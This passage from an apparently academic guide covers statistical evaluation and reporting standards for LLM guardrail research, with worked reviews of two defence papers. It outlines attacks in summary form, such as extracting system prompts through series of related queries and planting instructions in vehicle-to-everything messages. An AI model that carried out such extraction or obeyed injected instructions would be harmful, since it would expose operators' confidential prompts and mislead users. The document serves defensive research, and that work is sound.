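2. Have two people label them independently under the written policy, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing whether the guardrail was on.
3. Report how often the two people agreed, and how they settled disagreements.
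4. Estimate the share h of successful attacks that the judge recognises and the share f of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, weighting each sample by its share of all the replies.

If s is the true ASR, the judge will report sh + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives

s = (reported ASR − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the judge labels 80% of successful attacks as successes (h = 0.80) and 5% of failed attacks as successes (f = 0.05). A reported fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 30% to 10% corresponds to a true fall from 33.3% to 6.7%, so the judge's errors hid part of the benefit. If h is barely larger than f, the judge can hardly distinguish successes from failures, and no correction will help. Authors should estimate h and f separately with and without the guardrail, because a guardrail that rewrites replies can change how often the judge is wrong.

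Checking only the replies that the judge labeled successful takes less work, but it can't reveal successes the judge missed. Bin Safi's Llama grader labeled none of the Gemma replies successful, so there would have been nothing to check.

### How many items are enough

Beyer and colleagues note that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Most of the RAG defence papers surveyed earlier left out such intervals.

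The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates near 0% or 100%. If a filter makes k errors on n items, and p = k/n, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A common simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give two errors in 100 an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative error rate is impossible.

| False alarms | Measured FPR | 95% Wilson interval |
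|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 200 in 10,000 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The wide interval in the top row matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If one request in a thousand is an attack and the filter catches 95% of attacks, precision is about 14% at an FPR of 0.6% and about 1% at an FPR of 7.0%.

A guardrail that raises no false alarms in a test can still have an FPR above zero. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound very close to 3/n. Zero false alarms in 100 items therefore shows only that the FPR is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

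Authors should plan to test more than the minimum number of items. A filter with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 items. Authors would need roughly 20,000 items to have about a 79% chance of showing that its FPR is below 0.1%.

Reviewers can reasonably accept a small set of compute-heavy adaptive attacks and still ask for thousands of harmless prompts. Beyer and colleagues point out that testing for wrongful refusals takes one reply per prompt, while some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of model runs. Testing a filter that reads only the request doesn't require a reply at all.

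Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model several times, varying the set-up in small ways that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. A narrow interval around any of these figures would exclude most of the others.

### Near-duplicates and variants of one prompt

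The formulas above assume that each item provides separate evidence. Bin Safi's 900 prompts came from 100 requests, and a guardrail that recognises a request in one style may well recognise it in the other eight. If a test contains n items in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 900 prompts come in groups of nine versions, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the test gives about as much information as 180 independent prompts. If all nine versions always gave the same result, it would give only as much as 100. The same correction applies to false alarms. If 3,000 harmless items come from filling in 300 templates ten times each, and the filter treats all ten versions alike, zero errors gives an upper bound of about 1% on the false-alarm rate, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent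 items would give.

Authors can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap. They draw base prompts at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, and include every variant of each prompt they draw. They recalculate the rate, repeat the process a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Bin Safi gives these intervals. A paper that does not use them should at least state how many base prompts it started with. For example, the 8,877 adversarial questions in the benchmark from Yang and colleagues come from 538 base questions covering 269 points of policy.

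### Two guardrails on the same items

Suppose guardrail A catches 850 of 1,000 attacks and guardrail B catches 870. If they were tested on different attacks, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, too wide to tell which was better. If they were tested on the same attacks, the authors can look at the attacks that only one of them caught.

| | Both catch | Only A catches | Only B catches | Neither catches |
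|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 840 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Case 2 | 720 | 130 | 150 | 0 |

The totals are the same in both cases. In case 1, B wins 30 of the 40 attacks on which the guardrails differ. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time, so B is very probably better on attacks of this kind. In case 2, B wins 150 of 280, which could easily be luck. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used to compare a filter's verdicts on the same request in two dialects. It works equally well for comparing results with and without a guardrail.

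Readers cannot run the test from the two detection rates alone, so authors should report the four counts or release the verdict on each item. If the attacks include variants of the same prompts, the comparison also needs a cluster bootstrap.

### Missing verdicts

Some items end the test without a verdict because the guardrail timed out, the judge refused to assess the reply, or the software could not interpret the answer. Leaving these items out can change a result considerably. Suppose a guardrail returns verdicts on 900 of 1,000 attacks and catches 855. Its detection rate is 95% if the missing 100 are left out, 85.5% if they count as misses, and 95.5% if they count as caught.

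The missing items are unlikely to be random. Long inputs are more likely to time out, and an LLM judge may be more likely to refuse to judge the most harmful replies. Refusals can also remove items while researchers are building the test. Kim and colleagues used an LLM to rewrite requests in five dialects, and it refused some of them. They kept only the 2,216 harmful requests that it had rewritten in all five, so the most extreme requests may be under-represented.

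When a guardrail returns no verdict, how to count the result depends on what the deployed system does next. A missing verdict on an attack is a miss if the system lets the request through, and a missing verdict on a harmless request is a false alarm if the system blocks it. When the judge fails to label a reply, the authors can have a person label it, or report the attack success rate twice, counting the unlabeled replies first as successes and then as failures.

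## A minimum reporting standard

If a reviewer asks for a missing number after the experiments are over, producing it may take weeks of extra work. With a reporting checklist, authors know beforehand what to report and can collect most of it as they go. Several checklists exist, but they cover machine learning in general or its use in science and medicine, so they need adapting for guardrails.

### What existing checklists ask for

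NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, added a reproducibility checklist to its submission process in 2019. Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe it as part of a programme that also included a code submission policy and a community-wide challenge to reproduce results. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader paper checklist, the organisers took ideas and some exact wording from the earlier one.

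The April 2026 version of the NeurIPS checklist has 16 items. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and can add a short justification. The organisers reject without review any paper that omits the checklist, but a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors could answer "yes" to every relevant item and still leave large gaps in a guardrail paper's reporting.

| NeurIPS item | What authors have to answer | What a guardrail paper could still omit |
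|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims | Whether the main claims match the results and how far they generalise | A comparison with having no guardrail |
| 7. Statistical significance | Whether the main results have error bars, intervals or tests | The false-positive rate (FPR), if the detection rate has an interval |
| 8. Compute resources | What hardware and time the experiments needed | The delay that the guardrail adds for each user |
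| 11. Safeguards | Whether the authors restrict the use of risky models they release | Any evidence that the guardrail works |
| 12. Licences | Which version of each existing model or dataset they used | The dates on which they used a hosted model |

The "Safeguards" item concerns responsible release. It applies to authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse, so the developers of a new jailbreak filter could correctly answer "not applicable". An adequate safeguard might be a set of guidelines that users have to accept. The NeurIPS code of ethics also requires safeguards for high-risk releases, under "Responsible release and publication strategy".

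*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 questions for scientific research that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the questions, and each comes with guidelines on how to answer it. Authors, referees and journals can all use the list, so authors can see in advance what a referee will look for.

Medicine has two checklists written specifically for LLMs, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, both published in 2024. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drew on both to review radiology papers. They checked whether the papers reported the exact model version, the date of use, the full prompts, how many times the researchers asked each question, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. All of these matter for a guardrail that uses an LLM to judge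 messages, but none of the elements they checked concerns attackers or how rare attacks are.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal closest to a standard for safety claims. It suggests five more checklist questions for papers on the most capable models. The questions apply when authors use a result, such as a benchmark score, in the abstract or conclusion to argue that a model's safeguards are adequate, but not when they only report the score. Authors would then list each safety claim and state which version they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which other components were running, and these requirements transfer easily to guardrails.

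### Two protocols for testing attack detectors

Goehausen and Sousa wrote the Gate AI protocol to evaluate Gate, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks that their company, Constellation Network, offers to customers. They therefore have a commercial interest in the results, but other authors could use ideas from the protocol.

The best of these is the use of a single threshold for all 16 public benchmarks, which together contain 12,111 prompts. Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that kept the FPR at or below 1%. Tuning the threshold separately for each benchmark gives better scores, but a deployed filter has to screen mixed traffic at one setting. Gate caught 95.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1.0%. At a looser threshold it caught 98.9%, and the FPR rose to 4.2%. Precision at the stricter threshold was 99.6%, but their other figures imply that about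 73% of the test prompts were attacks. Precision would be far lower in a service where attacks are rare.

Goehausen and Sousa also collected the published results of competing detectors and found that the FPR was the measure least often available. They show this in a chart without giving a count, but it is the most direct evidence so far that developers and testers of these detectors often omit the FPR.

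Other parts of the protocol are weaker in practice than in principle. The team groups near-identical prompts and runs a test that never splits a group between training and testing, but the headline results come from another test that allows such splits. Goehausen and Sousa write in one place that they chose the main threshold on the same predictions they then scored, and in another that they used separate validation data. They also disclose that the deployed version was trained further on internal data, so customers are not using exactly the model in the paper.

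Selective reporting is a more serious problem in the comparisons at matched FPRs. For a given benchmark, Goehausen and Sousa move Gate's threshold until its FPR equals a competitor's published one, which is fair. But for every competitor except Lakera Guard, they report the matched result only if the move raises Gate's score. They compare Gate with Lakera Guard on seven benchmarks, but only two of these comparisons are true matches, and one of those two is at an FPR of 29.5%, far too high for most services. A standard should therefore require authors to report every matched comparison they make.

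In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of attack in a model's internal activations, using 40 kinds of attack on five open models. The detector has two parts and raises an alert if either fires, so they gave each part half of the permitted FPR. They set both thresholds on hard negatives, including encoded text, long passages and ordinary discussions of security. When they left one kind of attack out of training at a time, the detector caught 81.1% of the attacks it had not been trained on, at an average FPR of 0.70%. When they left out a category of five kinds, it caught 78.1%.

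Guo and colleagues report each model separately, so readers can see that the FPR was about 0.5% on four of the models and 1.55% on the fifth, which the average alone does not show. They also keep the numerator and denominator of every rate they record, along with the model, the attack and the judge. With those counts, a reader can check whether a low FPR was measured on enough harmless items. They state as a limit on their claims that their attackers did not adapt to the detector.

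### Eleven items, scaled to the claim

The standard below has eleven items. Two apply to a design proposal, nine to a claim that a component detects something, and all eleven to a claim that a deployed system is safer. The guardrails in the sample wording are invented. "New" marks material drafted for this standard. The other items each adapt a named source.

Every paper should report these two:

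| Item | Reason | Adequate wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The kind of claim, and what remains untested | Readers may mistake a design for a proven defence | "We propose a gateway for email agents. We have not tested whether it reduces harm." | NeurIPS, items 1 and 2 |
| 2. Which traffic reaches the guardrail | A guardrail cannot stop what bypasses it | "The gateway checks tool calls sent through it. Code that opens its own network connection bypasses it." | New |

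A paper that claims detection should add seven more:

| Item | Reason | Adequate wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Exact versions, dates, prompts and settings | A model update can change the detection rate | "We ran version 2.1 of the filter on June 3–9, 2026, at temperature 0. Appendix A gives its full prompt." | TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, as applied by Suh and colleagues |
| 4. Detection rate and FPR at one threshold fixed before the test, with counts and intervals | Either rate alone can make a useless filter look good | "We set the threshold on validation data. On the test set, the filter caught 820 of 1,000 attacks (82.0%; 95% interval 79.5% to 84.3%) and flagged 9 of 10,000 harmless prompts (0.09%; 0.05% to 0.17%). No verdicts were missing." | Goehausen and Sousa; Guo and colleagues; NeurIPS, item 7 |
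| 5. The kinds of harmless items, enough of them for the FPR claimed, and precision at several base rates | False alarms depend on the test items, and precision on how rare attacks are | "The filter flagged 3 of 9,000 ordinary prompts and 6 of 1,000 that resemble attacks. Its precision would be 48% if one request in 1,000 were an attack and 90% if one in 100 were." | Hard negatives from Guo and colleagues; the rest new |
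| 6. Where the attacks came from, which kinds are missing, any overlap with the training data, and whether the attacker could adapt | Detectors do best on attacks like those in their training data | "The attacks come from four collections that we left out of training. We found no near-copies in the training data. The attacks include no encoded text, and the attacker did not know about the filter." | Goehausen and Sousa; Guo and colleagues |
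| 7. Results for simpler and existing alternatives on the same items at the same FPR | Something cheaper may work as well | "At the same FPR, a keyword list caught 310 of these attacks, a general model 760 and the best released filter we found 790." | Matched FPR from Goehausen and Sousa; choice of alternatives new |
| 8. Who labelled the items or judged the replies, under what policy, and how often they agreed | Every rate depends on the labels | "Two people labelled the items independently under the policy in Appendix B and agreed on 97%. A third person settled the rest." | Judge and rubric from Vishwarupe and colleagues; agreement new |
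| 9. What others can inspect, and why the authors withhold the rest | Other people need to be able to repeat the test | "The code, the harmless prompts and the verdict on every item are public. Researchers can apply for the attack prompts, some of which still work on current products." | NeurIPS, item 5; Vishwarupe and colleagues |

A claim about a deployed system needs two more:

| Item | Reason | Adequate wording | Source |
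|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Harmful outcomes and completed tasks in the whole system, with and without the guardrail, including against an attacker who adapts | Catching a prompt does not always prevent harm, and blocking everything is useless | "Attackers made the agent send out private data in 96 of 400 attempts without the filter and 16 of 400 with it. Attackers who saw each refusal and had 50 tries succeeded on 71 of 100 targets without it and 38 with it. The agent finished 186 of 200 harmless tasks without it and 181 with it." | New |
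| 11. Added delay and cost, for typical and slow requests | An average can hide a slow minority | "On one graphics processor, half of the checks take under 0.06 seconds and 95% take under 0.6 seconds. A thousand checks cost about 4 cents." | NeurIPS, item 8; Goehausen and Sousa |

Gate's timings show why item 11 covers slow requests as well as typical ones. Its median check takes 0.053 seconds, but about a tenth of requests go on to a second stage, and the 95th percentile is 0.571 seconds.

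A paper that claims only to beat an alternative should report the nine items for a detection claim. A paper that claims a guaranteed property should report the two items for a design proposal, plus the proof or mechanism that supports the guarantee. NeurIPS already asks for complete proofs and the full set of assumptions for theoretical results.

Item 5 requires enough harmless items to support the claimed FPR. A simple rule is to claim no FPR lower than the upper end of the 95% interval. The invented filter has a measured FPR of 0.09%, but the interval reaches 0.17%, so its developers could write "below 0.2%" but not "below 0.1%".

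Authors may answer "not measured" to any item, as long as they narrow the claim to match. Without that option, they might guess or leave the item out. Details can go in an appendix, but the abstract should state any limit on the main claim.

### The cost to small teams

Filling in the answers should not take long. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that authors could tell within minutes whether their five questions apply and answer them in full in several hours. The experiments take more work. Running a general model as a baseline is cheap, as the BELLS-O prices showed, but paying people to check labels is expensive. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 83 hours to check the labels of 10,000 harmless prompts. A small team could check 1,000 in about eight person-hours and limit its claim about the FPR to what 1,000 items can support.

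NeurIPS allows authors to leave out error bars that would take too much computing to produce. This is reasonable when producing them means retraining a large model several times, but it does not excuse a missing interval for item 4, which can be calculated from two counts with a formula.

Adaptive attacks can be expensive, so the standard requires them only for claims about deployed systems. A team that cannot afford them can claim detection and state that its attackers did not adapt. Large companies will find it easier to support the broadest claims, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. But a filter faces the same attackers whoever built it, so accepting weaker evidence from small teams would pass the risk on to users.

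### Confidential traffic and dangerous attack data

The best harmless test items are often messages from real users, which companies usually cannot publish. Companies can still report how they sampled the messages, how many of each kind they used, and how many the filter flagged. They can also run the filter at the same threshold on a public dataset, so that outsiders can check one result.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for such cases. Public release is the default. If release would create a material risk, independent reviewers examine the evidence in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate. If that is also impossible, authors can mention the result as context but not as evidence that their safeguards are sufficient. For the most dangerous material, they suggest a panel of five to seven people, with a pilot of at most five papers a year.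 The pilot could not handle the number of guardrail papers, but they would let a single expert review evidence that is confidential without being hazardous. Customer messages would usually qualify, and the expert could confirm the counts inside the company's own systems.

Publishing attack data may help attackers. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Only 6% had appropriate ethical guidance in their code repositories, although most of the papers discussed ethics. In the public files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, they found 1,803 model replies to successful jailbreaks.

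Reviewers rarely need those replies to be public. Authors can publish the attack methods, the number of attacks of each kind and the filter's result for each item, with each item identified by a code number. Researchers who need the prompts can apply for them. Someone then has to answer applications for years, and authors could refuse people they expect to be critical. A university or a public institute would be a better gatekeeper than a company that sells the filter.

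Old, widely copied attacks need no such protection. Withholding them would make the test harder to repeat without keeping anything from attackers.

### Box-ticking

Authors can tick "yes" on a checklist without much thought, and reviewers may not check the answers. Publishing the answers helps a little. NeurIPS prints each completed checklist with the final paper, and the main computational-linguistics conferences began doing the same in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Software might help too. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS experiment in which an LLM compared submissions with the checklist and only the authors saw the results.

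Asking for sentences with numbers in them is probably a better protection than either. An author who tested only 50 easy prompts can tick "yes, we report false alarms", but writing "0 of 50" shows the reader how weak the test was. Mistakes can still get through, as in the sample submission Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote to illustrate their proposal, where training "reduces" a refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

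People may also interpret the same item differently. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, designed a form for recording what could have inflated a benchmark score, and two coders from outside their team used the same categories to assess published documents. The coders' agreement ranged from κ = 0.00 to 0.35 across the variables, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated the work, agreement with the first attempt was 0.84, so carelessness does not explain the gap. The two coders disagreed mostly about whether a question applied to a document, and much less about what the document contained. Kappa can look too low when nearly every document gets the same code, but two of the five variables without that problem also missed the agreement threshold that the team had set in advance.

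Tying each item to a kind of claim should reduce such disagreements, but nobody has tested whether two reviewers would apply these eleven items the same way. They are most likely to disagree about item 1, because authors can imply in an abstract that a system is safer without explicitly claiming it. If reviewers disagree about the kind of claim, the editor can ask the authors to state the claim in one sentence.

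An author can also complete all eleven items honestly and still have a poor guardrail, or have tested it against weak attacks. The answers make these problems easier to see, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the attacks were strong enough.

### Whether guidelines change what authors report

The evidence that reporting guidelines improve LLM papers is thin. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies published before TRIPOD-LLM appeared with those published from then until the end of 2024.

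| What the study reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of use | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Settings such as temperature | 13.7% | 19.4% |

Only the fall in full prompts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence doesn't justify blaming the guideline for this fall. Over the same period, the share of studies that gave some of their prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%, and there was no significant trend in full prompts within either period. Many of the later studies must also have been finished before the guideline existed, because Suh and colleagues sorted studies by publication date and the later group covers only five months. They warn that this was too short to measure the guideline's effect. The review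 does show that the new guideline brought no quick improvement.

Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, assessed 23 kidney medicine studies against the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline. They had searched for the studies four days before the guideline came out, so the review cannot show whether it improved reporting. Most of the studies described their background and aims well. They often left out details of their data and prompts, and few shared code. The review is a useful record of what authors omitted before the guideline existed, and a later review could use it for comparison.

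Both reviews concern a guideline that authors were free to ignore. A conference might get better results by requiring answers to the eleven items at submission. To test this, it could require them from a random half of the authors who submit guardrail papers. Reviewers who did not know which group a paper was in could then count the missing figures.

The audit of safety benchmarks did not test a guideline either, but it shows that a "yes" to sharing code does not guarantee that the code will run. Of the 31 benchmark papers, 27 had a public repository and 24 had code to run. Two researchers tried each repository independently, with a limit of four hours, and Chu and colleagues counted the better result. The code worked for 21 papers, but for only 12 without changes. The most common problems were mismatched software versions and file locations that existed only on the developers' computers.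 If users repair a benchmark in different ways, two papers that name the same benchmark may report results from different tests.

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement between 2023 and late 2024 in how often benchmark code ran, but some half-years had as few as two papers, so they could easily have missed an improvement. Benchmarks whose code ran unchanged were cited more often than those with no public code. This is only a correlation, and papers by prominent authors were also cited more. Authors can catch most faults that stop code from running before submission by asking a colleague to follow the instructions on a computer that has never run the project.

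## Two papers reviewed from first reading to verdict

Two guardrail papers from 2026 each report a perfect score. In one, the guardrail raised no false alarms when its developers tested it on unfamiliar kinds of attack. In the other, the guardrail stopped all 500 attacks in the final test. Both papers report results on both false alarms and attacks, so a reviewer can start by checking the numbers instead of asking for them.

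ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main computational-linguistics conferences, advises reading a submission twice. On the first reading, the reviewer identifies the research question and the scope of the claim without looking at the results. On the second, the reviewer examines the evidence. In the form below, the reviewer fills in the claim after the first reading, most of the other rows during the second, and the row for what is missing only after reading the appendices.

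### AdvGuard: no false alarms on unseen attack families

A system prompt can contain business rules that a company wants to keep secret, and attackers try to extract it by asking the model many related questions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, propose a guardrail called AdvGuard that looks for such series of questions. It works in three stages:

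1. A small classifier scores each query and blocks those that openly try to extract the prompt.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Once a group of linked queries reaches 30, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in any group that stands out. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

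| Review form | AdvGuard |
|---|---|
| Claim | Detects extraction attempts, including unseen kinds, and limits leakage when attackers adapt |
| Operating point | Default thresholds; FPR from 0% to 3.4% and detection rate from 91% to 100% in the main tests |
| Harmless test data | Five collections of single prompts and three of conversations |
| Attack set | Four published attack methods, each left out of training once; two also run against the live guardrail |
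| Baselines | For detection, two existing filters at their default settings; for leakage, no defence and four other defences |
| Ablations | Stages added one at a time; simpler classifiers in place of the final network |
| Judge | Automatic comparison of the attacker's text with the true system prompt |
| Sample sizes | About 1,000 harmless and 1,000 attack graphs in each held-out test; number of secret prompts in the leakage tests not given |
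| Absent | Confidence intervals, the share of harmless sessions blocked, and an attacker who tries to evade the similarity links |

The paper does several things well. Nayan and colleagues specify what the attacker can do, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. They also tested AdvGuard by running it during two attacks that learn from the system's replies. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The leakage scores need no LLM judge because the true prompt is known. The paper also reports the 95th-percentile delay (55 milliseconds) alongside the average (33 milliseconds).

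The claim about false alarms needs more care. In each held-out test, Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard on three attack methods and tested it on the fourth. Over the four tests, it detected 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. Each test contained about 2,000 graphs (groups of linked queries), half of them harmless.

Zero errors on 1,000 harmless graphs gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the FPR, by the 3/n rule. If one graph in a thousand came from an attacker, precision could therefore be as low as 25%. If each of the four tests used different harmless graphs, for 4,000 in total, the bound would fall to about 0.075% and precision would be at least about 57%. The paper does not say whether the tests share their harmless graphs, and its authors could clarify this in one sentence.

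The attacks in these tests were new, but the harmless prompts in the training and test sets came from random splits of the same pool. Testing more harmless graphs of the same kind would therefore not show how AdvGuard treats unfamiliar users. The paper's other results suggest that the source of the prompts matters. In one set of tests, AdvGuard flagged none of the harmless sentences from film reviews but 3.4% of the school maths problems. At an FPR of 3.4%, precision would be about 3% if one query in a thousand were an attack.

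The held-out tests also seem to measure something different from the main tests. AdvGuard detected 99.98% of attacks from methods it had never seen, but as few as 91% in the main tests. A likely reason is that the held-out tests count ready-made graphs and so assess only the final network, while the main tests count individual queries passing through the whole system. If so, the abstract should not present the zero false-alarm rate as a result for the complete guardrail.

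In the ablation, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 11.5% of harmless queries from one collection of conversations and 18.3% from another, while the complete system wrongly flagged 0% and 3.2%. But the first stage can block a query before it reaches the later stages, which cannot undo the block. Either the first stage ran differently in the complete system or the final figures leave out its false alarms. Which of these happened is the most important question for the authors, because wrongly flagging 18% of harmless queries would make AdvGuard unusable in most services.

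One F1 score also conflicts with the description of the test. Nayan and colleagues say they used nine harmless queries for each attack. With that mix, an FPR of 3.40% and a detection rate of 99.95% give an F1 of about 87%, but they report 98.11%. In an appendix, they report 85.74% for the same FPR and a slightly lower detection rate, which fits the stated mix. The higher score would fit a test with almost equal numbers of attacks and harmless queries.

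The most useful hard negative for AdvGuard would be a long session of legitimate work. Someone who revises the same contract forty times sends many similar queries, and a false alarm would lock them out for the rest of the session. Nayan and colleagues recognise that editing text or code can produce groups of similar queries. But their three conversation datasets average only 4 to 12 turns, so few of the conversations would reach 30 linked queries on their own.

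Finally, the paper says AdvGuard has "consistently lower leakage" than other defences. That is true for two of the four other defences. A third, PromptKeeper, matches or beats AdvGuard in 24 of the 32 comparisons. AdvGuard still has an advantage because it needs only the queries, while PromptKeeper needs access to the system prompt and the model's replies.

### Guarded-V2X: no successful attacks in 500 trials

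V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") is the exchange of messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and traffic networks. An LLM can summarise these messages or advise a traffic operator, but an attacker could plant instructions in the messages. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) proposes a guardrail for such services called Guarded-V2X. A rule-based filter and a small classifier screen each message. An LLM then retrieves only signed documents and must reply in a fixed format that software can check. Several judges vote on whether to allow the result.

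| Review form | Guarded-V2X |
|---|---|
| Claim | Protects LLM services in traffic systems from manipulation, with 95% of checks finished within 150 milliseconds |
| Operating point | Threshold of 0.42, with an FPR of 2.7% and 2.0% of attacks missed |
| Harmless test data | Simulated traffic messages; a second test based on 500 real roadside advisories |
| Attack set | Scripted changes to message templates, in five families |
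| Baselines | No guardrail, a safety prompt, a simple check on outputs and three existing guardrails |
| Ablations | None that changes one part at a time |
| Judge | Not described for the final test |
| Sample sizes | 500 attack trials per system; 1,000 harmless messages each for development and testing |
| Absent | One consistent result without the guardrail, an attacker who adapts to it, and the share of harmless tasks completed |

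Dewangan and Msahli set sensible limits on their claim. They exclude braking and collision avoidance, which need much faster responses, and they say that a finite test with no successful attacks does not guarantee safety. They also acknowledge that the layers may fail on the same attacks.

The paper reports a 2.7% false alarm rate, but Dewangan and Msahli measured it on the same development data they used to choose the threshold. With 1,000 harmless messages, the 95% interval runs from 1.9% to 3.9%. They give the same rate for the classifier alone and for the complete guardrail, which is possible only if the rule filter, the format check and the judges never wrongly block a message that the classifier allows. Even if 2.7% is right, precision would be only about 3.5% if one message in a thousand were an attack.

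The results for attacks are harder to interpret, because the paper contains three very different results for having no guardrail.

| Test | Attack success with no guardrail | With Guarded-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| Early test with one-message attacks | 100% | 55% to 58% |
| Final test with two-message attacks, as reported | 0.6% | 0% |
| The same final test, as implied by a later comparison | about 35% | about 0.5% |

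The bottom row follows from the paper's statement that Guarded-V2X reduced attack success by 34.1 percentage points, or 98.6%, compared with an unprotected GPT-4.5-Turbo. Both figures can be correct only if the rate fell from about 34.6% to about 0.5%. The 100% in the top row may count every message the system accepted, since a system with no guardrail accepts everything. The final test instead counts unsafe replies.

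If the 0.6% is correct, the results do not show that the guardrail helps. Each unprotected model gave three unsafe replies in 500 trials, and Guarded-V2X gave none. If Guarded-V2X and an unprotected model were equally safe, all three failures would come from the same one of them about a quarter of the time. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which is the rate measured without the guardrail.

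A baseline of 0.6% would also mean that attacks succeeded far more often with the three existing guardrails than without them, because the paper reports attack success rates of 8.4% to 11.2% for them. Yet it says that all three reduced attack success. If the baseline is really about 35%, both Guarded-V2X and its competitors work well.

Some of the classifier's results are impossible if they come from a single set of data:

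- Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.42 supposedly reduced missed attacks from 2.4% to 2.0%. A higher threshold cannot catch more attacks.
- At the 0.30 threshold, the classifier was right on 94.9% of harmless messages and 97.6% of attacks. Its overall accuracy must lie between those figures, but the paper gives 98.5%.
- On the real roadside advisories, the paper reports an FPR of 3.1%, a miss rate of 4.2% and an AUC of 0.89. The curve behind the AUC never falls, so once it reaches a detection rate D at a false-positive rate F, the area under it is at least D(1 − F). Here that is 0.958 × 0.969, or about 0.93.

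These could be copying errors or figures from different runs, and a reviewer should not assume anything worse.

The stage-by-stage comparison cannot show why the guardrail works. The early version let through 57% of attacks and the final one let through none, but between the two, Dewangan and Msahli added layers, lowered the threshold and switched from one-message to two-message attacks. Any of these changes could account for the difference. In the early test on GPT-4.5-Turbo, the simple output check let through slightly fewer attacks (55.2%) than Guarded-V2X (57.2%).

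### Four verdicts

Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a submission's claims. If it doesn't, according to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims. For guardrail papers, it helps to add a third remedy, reporting more from experiments the authors have already run. Together with outright acceptance, these remedies give four possible verdicts.

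| Verdict | When to use it | Typical omission |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports every main claim | An extra attack or model that the claim does not cover |
| Accept if the claims are narrowed | The experiments are sound, but the wording goes beyond them | Adaptive attacks, languages other than English, or any test of a proposed design |
| Revise using data the authors already hold | The conclusion depends on figures the authors can calculate | The FPR at the reported threshold, raw counts, or results for each kind of attack |
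| Require new experiments or reject | The main claim depends on a test nobody ran, and a narrower claim would leave too little | Any harmless items, the result without the guardrail, or a test set kept apart from the training data |

The same omission can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a paper reports a detection rate but no FPR. If its authors ran the filter on harmless prompts and left out the result, they can supply it in an afternoon. If they tested only attacks, they need a new experiment, though a small one. An unchecked LLM judge usually calls for the third verdict, because people can label a sample of the stored replies without running the models again.

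A missing adaptive test is a reason to reject a paper only if the paper claims that its guardrail resists attackers who adapt. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claims, and that any other experiment belongs among the suggestions. It also warns against copying disclosed limitations into a review as reasons to reject. A reviewer who thinks a disclosed limitation undermines the main claim has to explain why.

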